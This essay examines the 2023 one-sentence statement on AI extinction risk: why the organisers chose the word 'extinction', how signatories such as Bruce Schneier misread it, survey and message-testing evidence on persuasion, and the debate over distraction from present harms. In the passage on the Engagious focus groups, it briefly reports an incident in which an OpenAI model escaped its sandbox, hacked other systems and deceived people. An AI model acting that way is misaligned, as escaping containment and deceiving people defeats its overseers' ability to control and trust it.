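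Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, he said. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Even within AI, he said, people wrongly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers". In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety described this second aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

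These are reasons for a short text with many famous names under it. They would apply equally well to a sentence about "catastrophic risk".

The simplest explanation is that the organisers treated "extinction" and "existential risk" as synonyms and picked "extinction" because more people understand it. They may not have felt that they were leaving anything out. The evidence for this is thin. In his New Scientist article, Krueger wrote of "human extinction risk (x-risk)", although "x-risk" usually stands for existential risk, which in Bostrom's sense also covers disasters that people survive. The organisers also mixed the terms when they announced the statement on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. They titled the post *Statement on AI Extinction*, and wrote that they hoped to bring "AI x-risk" further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that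 people can voice without seeming extreme.

Krueger saw dangers besides extinction. In the same article, he wrote that AI could displace humans economically and politically. He told Canada's parliament that even if companies kept control of superintelligent AI at first, he would expect AI to replace people throughout society and political power to pass to systems that make decisions too quickly for humans to take part.

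### Fewer claims, more names

A simple calculation illustrates Hendrycks's argument for brevity. If the Center had asked for thirty policies, and each sympathetic expert had an independent 95% chance of accepting each one, only about 21% would have accepted the whole list. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the loss would have been smaller, but each extra demand would still have reduced the number of signatures.

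The pause letter seems to support him, because few people at the leading AI companies signed it, while the heads of three of those companies signed the one-sentence statement, which contained no specific demands. But for these companies, signing the letter meant calling for a halt to their own work, and they would probably have refused however short it was.

The argument also applies better to remedies than to outcomes. Anyone who signs a list of policies endorses all of them, so each addition makes the list harder to sign. A list of possible disasters can be different, because anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction must also think it might cause extinction *or* a permanent dictatorship. Some people would still have objected to mentioning dictatorship as far-fetched or too political, so adding it might have lost the statement a few signatures, but it would not have had the same effect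 as adding a policy.

"Extinction" was a poor choice if the organisers wanted only as many signatures as possible, because a milder word would probably have put off fewer people. The governments at Bletchley settled on "catastrophic" that November. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the signatories, collected reactions to the statement in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* (2023). In one, George McGowan suggests that this was the strongest wording all the important signatories would accept. If so, whichever indispensable signatory thought the risk was lowest would have set the limit. This is a plausible guess by an outsider, but Hendrycks did not tell Roose of any stronger draft that somebody had refused to sign.

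The organisers got people to sign a statement about something as alarming as extinction by claiming very little about it. The economist Garett Jones, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, noticed how much the word "mitigating" helped. Cutting a small risk in half counts as mitigating it, so people could sign even if they thought extinction very unlikely.

Leaving things out can also put people off. One LessWrong reader had already seen several people dismiss the whole statement because it did not mention climate change.

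### Making a private worry public

Game theorists call something common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. In everyday speech, the term means whatever most people know. The difference matters when people are afraid to speak first.

In a hypothetical department of twenty researchers, twelve think AI might kill everyone, but each will say so in a meeting only if she expects at least five colleagues to back her up.

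1. At first, each of the twelve knows only her own mind. Nobody else has spoken, so she assumes that she is nearly alone and keeps quiet. Her silence then misleads the other eleven.
2. Somebody runs an anonymous poll and tells each researcher the result in confidence. Each now knows that twelve people are worried, but not whether the others know it too. A colleague who still feels alone may not back her up, so speaking remains risky.
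3. All twelve put their names on a public list on the same morning. Each can see who shares her worry, and knows that the others have seen the same list. She can now expect support, so she speaks.

A public list also spares everyone from having to speak first. The order in which the organisers approached people probably helped, because an employee who signs below Hinton takes less risk than someone who signs first.

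Unlike the argument about brevity, this one explains why the organisers chose the word "extinction". A signature reveals a private worry only if people without that worry would refuse to sign. Almost anyone would agree that AI could do serious harm, so 350 signatures on a sentence saying so would not have shown who feared extinction. If Krueger was right that extinction in particular was taboo, a sentence about "severe risks" would have left the taboo in place. The organisers never stated this reasoning, but it follows from their stated purpose, and it is the best explanation for why they used a word that was likely to put off some signatories.

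There are some signs that the list of signatories worked as the organisers intended. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist who had not signed, replied the following week in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He was not convinced, but he wrote that scientists he respected had signed, and he called for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". Earlier in the year, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed when a reporter asked about the claim that everyone on Earth would die. Mowshowitz noted that nobody laughed when the subject came up again at the White House after the statement.

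The Center for AI Safety also cited a new federal research plan, which called for work on "existential risk" from advanced AI, as evidence of a change at the White House. But governments take months to write such plans, so a statement from the previous week can hardly have prompted it.

The list revealed little new about its most famous signatories. Sam Altman had co-written a post about "existential risk" eight days earlier, and Hinton had left his job to talk about the dangers. The list was probably more informative about the many academics who signed. Haydn Belfield, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, counted more than 250 university professors.

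An isolated academic most needs to know whether anybody nearby shares the worry, so a supporter on LessWrong complained that the Center was slow to publish new signatures. Few researchers were going to collaborate with Hinton or Demis Hassabis, but many could have used the name of somebody at their own university. A volunteer replied that the organisers were still checking signatures and would publish only names above a certain bar, to give the list more authority. A list of eminent people impresses journalists, but it may leave out the colleagues a nervous junior researcher is looking for.

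Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, made a much broader claim about the result. Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, quoted him in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* as saying the statement showed that people "commonly accepted" the threats from AI as real. But a list of several hundred names could show only what those people thought, and other leading scientists, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, still disagreed.

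The wider public did not remember the message either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people "discovered" that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The panic began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the company, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier, and newspapers around the world had reported it.

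Part of the shock in 2026 came from the numbers, which the organisers of the 2023 statement had left out. Coxon also wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the 2023 statement made the leaders' fears only partly public. They had acknowledged the danger once, in a sentence that gave no probability, and many of them remained guarded in public afterwards.

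### Easy to grasp and hard to defend

Two other possible reasons for choosing extinction appear in discussions of existential risk, though the organisers did not give either of them.

The first reason is that extinction is easy to understand. Toby Ord, who signed the statement, discussed his book *The Precipice* in an interview with Andy Fitch. Fitch asked for examples of existential catastrophes that do not kill everyone, but Ord began with extinction, calling it "the most striking and most graspable form of existential risk". He then needed several sentences to describe two others, and either would be hard to fit into a one-sentence statement. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilisation and must live as foragers for ever. In the other, a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the planet and enslaves its people. Ord conceded that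 this second outcome might still sound technologically impossible.

But people can understand what extinction is without knowing how AI would cause it. One LessWrong reader had seen discussions of the statement turn to deepfakes, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases, but never to an AI that uses people's atoms for something else, and wondered what the signatories themselves had in mind. As Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hendrycks gave a partial answer in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, saying there were "numerous pathways" to disaster, including the use of AI to make bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. A vivid word can also make people suspicious. The physicist Sean Carroll, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that AI could have terrible effects but found the focus on extinction "overly sensationalist".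 Surveys and experiments can test whether such language persuades the public.

The second possible reason is that an AI killing everyone would be terrible on almost any view of ethics. It would kill eight billion people, which matters even to those who care only about people now alive, and it would prevent all future generations from existing. Others would object that nobody has the right to kill people who have not consented, or that a religion or nation they love would end. All of these people can sign the same sentence without agreeing on which objection matters most.

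They would find it much harder to agree on which futures would be catastrophes if humanity survived. Suppose machines do all the work, make all the important decisions, and keep people healthy and entertained. Some would call that paradise, while others would object that people had lost their freedom. They would also disagree about whether stagnation is a catastrophe, since many people do not share Bostrom's ambitions for humanity.

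Two readers who commented on the LessWrong announcement agreed that an AI killing everyone would be a disaster, and disagreed only when somebody asked them to compare extinction with something else. One would rather humanity died out gently, because a last generation chose not to have children, than have trillions of people suffer inescapable torture. The other, a parent, would accept an enormous amount of suffering to keep humanity in existence. A statement that listed several outcomes might have led its signatories to make similar comparisons and disagree too.

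This argument also has limits. People agree that killing everyone would be bad, but they agree less about extinction itself. Some of the moral views that Hilary Greaves describes give little reason to regret an early end to humanity if nobody suffers as a result. Some people don't even object to replacement by machines. Mowshowitz summarises, with evident horror, the economist Robin Hanson's argument that natural selection will change our descendants beyond recognition anyway, so we should not be partial to humans over AI.

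More importantly, the argument does not justify leaving out every other outcome. It is a fair reason to omit stagnation, and perhaps comfortable dependence on machines. But hardly anybody would defend the permanent tyranny of Ord's "world in chains", and Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be bad would not defend it. The organisers could have mentioned that outcome without asking anyone to accept a controversial theory of the good life.

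Krueger (2026) has since argued for putting extinction first on different grounds. In a January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, he writes that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". People do have to survive before they can fix anything else, but a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would also make most other efforts pointless. The essay is also weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2023.

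### What Bruce Schneier thought he had signed

Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in a blog post titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over. He had believed that this was what the statement said, and he was surprised by the headlines.

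He said that the month before, he had given a talk about technologies becoming too powerful for our systems of government, with AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons among his examples. When the statement reached him, he saw pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI and put them "in the same bucket". He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, and called that "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

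The grammar of the sentence makes this mistake easier. Its main claim is that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and the comparison suggests how high a priority. The sentence assumes that the risk exists. Schneier agreed with the main claim and passed over the assumption.

Hendrycks had wanted a text that could unite people who disagreed about specific risks. Schneier signed it although he disagreed with other signatories about whether the one risk it named existed. His signature undermines the common-knowledge argument, which depends on readers being able to infer a signatory's beliefs from a signature. Anyone who saw his name on 30 May and concluded that he feared extinction was wrong. He also agreed with critics who wanted more weight on AI's urgent present harms, which readers could not have guessed from the list.

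Jones remarked that comparing AI to both pandemics and nuclear war allowed for a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz replied that the word "extinction" was "not at all ambiguous", though he expected some people to keep insisting that those who warn of extinction do not mean it literally. Schneier's post shows that even a signatory could miss the literal meaning.

We can't tell from one case how common the misreading was. Plenty of signatories clearly meant what they signed. Hinton, for instance, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios. But Schneier's job is to find flaws that other people miss, and if he overlooked the word, some other signatories probably did too. He might not have signed a longer text that spelled out the claim, and the list would then have been shorter and more accurate. One LessWrong reader suggested asking the same eminent people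 how likely they thought each risk was, which would have shown where they disagreed.

By October 2023, Schneier on Security had published *AI Risks*, an essay that presents warnings of extinction as the view of a rival camp. It describes the "doomsayers" as the loudest group in the debate, with a "frightening, dystopian vision" of AI wiping out all life on Earth.

### Too weak for some supporters

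The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which reassured Schneier, annoyed some of the people most worried about AI. A LessWrong commenter welcomed the statement as a necessary step but thought it fell just short of an admission that the probability of extinction was substantial. The commenter also thought nuclear war did not belong beside AI because it could not kill everyone, and that engineered pandemics, which might one day be able to, were a less urgent threat. A nuclear war would leave survivors with a second chance, unlike extinction. This is Derek Parfit's point about the two nuclear wars, and the commenter felt the statement had obscured it.

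Another reader called this splitting hairs, arguing that not everyone treats extinction as uniquely bad. Someone who counts only expected deaths, the reader said, could reasonably worry more about a 5% chance of nuclear war than about a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. The first commenter still thought it far better for humanity to recover from a disaster and flourish for ages than to face "lights out, for everyone, forever".

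The commenter also had a tactical objection. Many sceptics were explaining the statement as a ploy by large companies to win favourable regulation, and vague expressions of concern by important people fit that theory. If the signatories had said plainly that their work might kill everyone, the sceptics would have had to decide whether the signatories were mad or had a serious reason for saying it. This may be too hopeful, because several of the sceptics Mowshowitz quotes understood the word "extinction" and still called the warning a marketing strategy.

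Hendrycks may instead have meant the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to be about how societies prepare for disasters. The Center for AI Safety's press release quotes him as saying that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He mentioned pandemics as a danger that the public had ignored until COVID-19 arrived. If he meant the comparison this way, it does not matter whether a nuclear war would leave survivors. But nothing in the statement's wording indicates that he did, and the press release's headline compared the size of the dangers.

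No wording could have satisfied both Schneier and the commenter. Dropping the comparison, or plainly claiming that AI might well kill everyone, would have pleased the commenter but probably lost Schneier's support. The Center for AI Safety first published the sentence under the title "Statement on AI Risk" and has since made the word "extinction" more prominent by renaming the web page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

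## Does talk of extinction persuade people?

Three days after the extinction statement came out, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began showing its exact 22 words to Americans online. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, reports the results (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). Elsey and Moss analysed answers from 2,407 adults, adjusting them to match the US population in age, income, education, party and other characteristics. They estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against.

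Other surveys with the same wording produced quite different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% did. Elsey and Moss had also found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though they still expected a majority of that group to support the statement.

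The statement was popular, then, but we can't tell from these surveys whether the word "extinction" helped, because every respondent saw it. It did put some people off. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. The next, at 23.4%, was that AI would not cause extinction, though some who gave this reason accepted that AI might pose other risks. If that share applies to the 26% who disagreed in the first survey, about 6% of American adults objected to the claim about extinction itself. A different word might have won over some of them but lost other people.

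### Agreement without much worry

Elsey and Moss also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, pulled up by a minority of very high answers. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. These numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered a scale of verbal answers, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely".

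In June, an estimated 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question in April, before the statement came out, and the answers had barely changed. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Any immediate effect of the statement on everyday worry must have been small.

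Nor do people who think extinction likely necessarily treat AI as an urgent political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely and still did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% of the sample who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in eighteen. Rounding makes such small numbers uncertain, but the belief seems to have made very little difference to how people ranked AI. (The poll came before the online panic of September 2026, which may have changed this.)

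Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports similar results. In one of its surveys, 69% of Americans expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. Yet AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Elsey and Moss warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies, and that others might support such policies while rejecting the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The second possibility matches what the research firm Engagious later heard in focus groups. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in July supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about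 future catastrophes. If this holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support regulation.

### Do arguments change people's estimates?

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which the research group AI Impacts tested ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, and then estimated again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average increase was about 1.3%.

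In an earlier, much smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Participants also struggled to tell a good argument from an irrelevant one. As a control, AI Impacts presented a passage about AI contributing to music production as an argument that AI threatens humanity, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

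The argument from expert opinion, which is closest to what the Center for AI Safety published, did worst at raising estimates, possibly because of its wording. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, but participants had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that the expert figure may have pulled their estimates down. The extinction statement avoided that problem by giving no number. But Engagious found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which also appeal to authority, were fairly convincing to liberals and unconvincing to conservatives.

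A longer and more personal presentation had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and answered questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

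These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and most already agreed with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group. Some may have given higher numbers afterwards because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear.

Both studies also combined extinction with disempowerment in a single question. Someone whose estimate rose by ten points could have become more afraid of human extinction, or of people living under the control of machines.

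### Extinction against jobs, children and the environment

Two studies have compared extinction directly with other harms, and in both, people were least willing to act in response to extinction. Willingness to act is a harder test of persuasion than agreement.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling, judged by how likely they were to make the respondent do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential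 risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages well but can't show how much effect any of them has. The ranking would look the same whether every message made people more willing to act or none did. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about a theme. One odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a weak line about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

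The campaign research group Social Change Lab ran a larger test in Britain in March 2026. According to the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it was a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

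The gap in scores is large, but the leading harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that scores on the index are relative to the highest-scoring harm. A score of 14 would then not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. That figure covers the whole trial, so it does not show which harm produced the most signatures.

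The two studies used different methods in different countries, which makes their similar findings about extinction more convincing. Their findings differ more on what should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test, which did not include an environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one.

A message that comes last can also still be useful. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports experiments in which stories about future catastrophe did raise concern. According to the LessWrong post itself, a three-person team at ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Neither study tested what works on experts, the people the Center for AI Safety wanted to sign its one-sentence statement.

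Engagious found that a real incident could make catastrophe more believable. For its second round of focus groups, in August 2026, it replaced the warnings from company heads with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the isolated "sandbox" meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants who might have dismissed talk of catastrophe as fearmongering now took it seriously, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

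The script Engagious recommends lists "humans using AI to gain control over others" among future problems. This is the closest any of these tests came to a warning about concentrated power. Participants also heard about catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens humans on its own, so nobody can tell how much this item affected them.

### Three psychological objections

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people might resist warnings of extinction.

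1. *People avoid thinking about death.* According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. They may therefore dismiss a message such as "everyone dies", even if it first catches their attention.
2. *People underestimate exponential growth.* If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up very quickly. Someone who expects steady change will find such a scenario unrealistic and see little urgency.
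3. *People engage more with what relates to their own lives.* Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. Most people know somebody who has lost a job, but nobody has had their body taken apart by tiny machines.

All three come from research in other fields. The paper acknowledges that applying them to AI is "inferential" and that it has no direct experimental evidence for doing so. Its message test showed that existential risk scored badly but did not show why.

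The objection about death is the hardest to reconcile with their other evidence. They point out that news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots caused a surge in internet searches, far larger than any interest in "AI extinction", but those stories are also about death. They also praise *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for influencing public opinion, which they attribute to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it means that a familiar kind of mass death can hold people's attention, so the trouble with AI would be its unfamiliarity.

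Poor intuition for exponential growth could explain why people doubt that AI will become dangerous within a few years. But the extinction statement gave no timetable, so poor intuition for growth can't explain much about how people responded to it.

The lack of personal reference points fits the results better, since messages about jobs and children did well. Yet people often worry more about harm to others than to themselves. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 survey, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. The one-year limit may explain some of the gap.

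Experiments on other subjects suggest that making a danger feel personal does not reliably change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about how a distant problem might affect their own lives. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue, or wrote with the AI about something unrelated. One experiment covered cuts to science funding (1,007 people), and another covered cyberattacks against satellites (894 people).

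Personal stories made the danger feel closer than the expert-written story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. They shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with the unrelated writing, the shift for science funding was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, which could explain part of the difference.

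Research on climate messages gives even less support. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared AI-written letters from the future with a factual climate report in a test with 1,654 people. The letters did not increase support for climate policy or willingness to donate, and a letter from a "future child" worked no better than one from a "future person". Trippenbach and colleagues cite more encouraging examples, such as research on the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and suggest that worries about AI might combine into one political cause, as worries about air quality and wildlife did. They call this analogy a "heuristic, not a prediction". We can't tell from these climate studies how people respond to warnings about AI.

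### Nobody has tested dystopia or stagnation

No published experiment appears to have tested lasting dystopia or permanent stagnation as a separate message. The evidence that extinction motivates people poorly therefore does not show that the outcomes missing from the 2023 statement would have motivated them better. Those outcomes might have done worse, since jobs and children motivate people more than extinction does because they are close to people's lives, and a plateau in technology centuries from now is remote from them.

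The three objections do give different predictions, which an experiment could test. If thoughts of death are the main obstacle, any disaster that people survive should do better than extinction. If unfamiliarity is the obstacle, a permanent dictatorship should do well, because millions of people have lived under dictators, while a slow loss of influence to machines should do badly. Four versions of the warning would separate the two explanations:

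| | Resembles something people have lived through | Resembles nothing people have lived through |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | A pandemic that somebody designs with AI | An AI that kills people to use their atoms |
| People survive | A dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow | Machines gradually take over every important decision |

A fifth version would warn of permanent stagnation, and a sixth would call for action on "the risks from AI" without naming an outcome. The rest of the sentence would match the Center's statement, including the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

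The researchers would then ask whether participants agreed, how worried they were, where they ranked AI among other problems, and which policies they would support even if it meant giving something up. The list of policies matters because a warning about dictatorship might increase support for limits on government surveillance without increasing support for a pause in AI development. Participants could also sign a real petition. Finally, they would explain in their own words what the sentence claimed, which would reveal misreadings like Bruce Schneier's.

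Researchers could afford such a test. If 60% of people agreed with one version and 65% with another, researchers would need about 1,500 people per version, or about 9,000 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a two-point difference would require more than 9,000 people per version.

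## Did extinction crowd out other concerns about AI?

In 2023 many critics called the talk of extinction a distraction, and most of them meant a distraction from present harms such as discrimination, fraud and misinformation. A different complaint is that it distracted from permanent disasters that people would survive. People often confuse the two complaints, but either could be true without the other. For example, newspapers could print more about biased algorithms every year without ever mentioning lasting dystopia.

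### The distraction argument

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a detailed reply to the extinction statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they accepted that some future AI might go rogue and kill everyone, but doubted that preventing this was a global priority, because a priority should be urgent as well as important.

They argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They thought most signatories believed instead that the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance nobody can predict. In that case, they argued, harms that AI is already doing deserve more weight. This is a fair challenge to the company heads, but a distant danger can still need early work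 if the safeguards take many years to build.

Lazar and his co-authors also asked, "why focus on extinction in particular?" They expected reckless or malicious people to do serious damage with AI long before any machine acted on its own, and they thought the greatest risks of technology had always come from people who used it to gain wealth and power. They argued that the company heads who signed were well placed to do that, and that the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen their position. They listed AI in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" among the more urgent risks, because it would undermine freedom. This is close to lasting dystopia, but they present the loss of freedom as a problem of today and never suggest it might be permanent.

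Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, made a different objection in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She asked why people had to frame something as an existential risk before it mattered: "Is extinction status that necessary for something to be important?" Her objection would hold even if the focus on extinction had drawn no attention away from other concerns. It is also awkward for anyone who wants disempowerment or dystopia to count as existential risks alongside extinction, since that position accepts the high standard and argues only that more outcomes meet it.

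Others suspected the companies' motives. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that the warning let firms such as OpenAI divert public attention from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce. The linguist Emily Bender called it a media stunt. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute made a similar charge in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Dan Hendrycks replied in the same article that it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

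The editors of Nature joined the argument in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes the editorial and a Washington Post article in which critics accuse those who worry about AI of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". This accusation is closer than most criticism of the time to the complaint that a focus on extinction leaves out other permanent disasters, although the critics may have had climate change in mind.

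Critics rarely explained how the distraction would work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly papers that set out the case against existential-risk talk systematically, and had to gather the arguments from blog posts, opinion pieces and social media. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay with two other co-authors, did offer a mechanism. People and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can fix on one subject. The essay's main worry was that AI would draw attention from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. (The extinction statement had named the last two itself.)

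Attention to extinction could also increase attention to other concerns about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that concern about one danger from AI generally does not reduce concern about another. For example, someone who learns that AI companies can't fully control their systems may also trust those companies less with personal data.

The dispute extends beyond attention to money and talent. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the complaint that work on existential risk attracts funding, students and influential government posts at the expense of work on present harms. It also reports that people on the other side dispute this imbalance. In July 2025, Brookings still argued for addressing the more urgent harms first, especially as researchers' resources were shrinking.

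Bristow and colleagues think it is mostly a caricature to describe two hostile camps, one concerned about social harms that are already happening and the other about a misaligned AI that kills everyone. A permanent AI-backed tyranny doesn't fit well with either camp's concerns, which may be one reason so few people in the dispute brought it up.

### Do frightening headlines reduce other worries?

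In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and another about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

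The existential headlines did what one would expect to fears of existential risk. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. For the distraction argument, what matters is how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms:

| Judgement about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change compared with control group | Adjusted p-value |
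|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck.

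Six of the seven changes in the table are positive, whereas most should be negative if reading about existential risk made people care less about bias and job losses. Only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. It shouldn't be ignored, but Study 3 is better evidence on the same question because it had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise.

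The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms, because participants could rate everything as serious, whereas editors and ministers have to choose what to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes and to support a petition, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not of months of coverage. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

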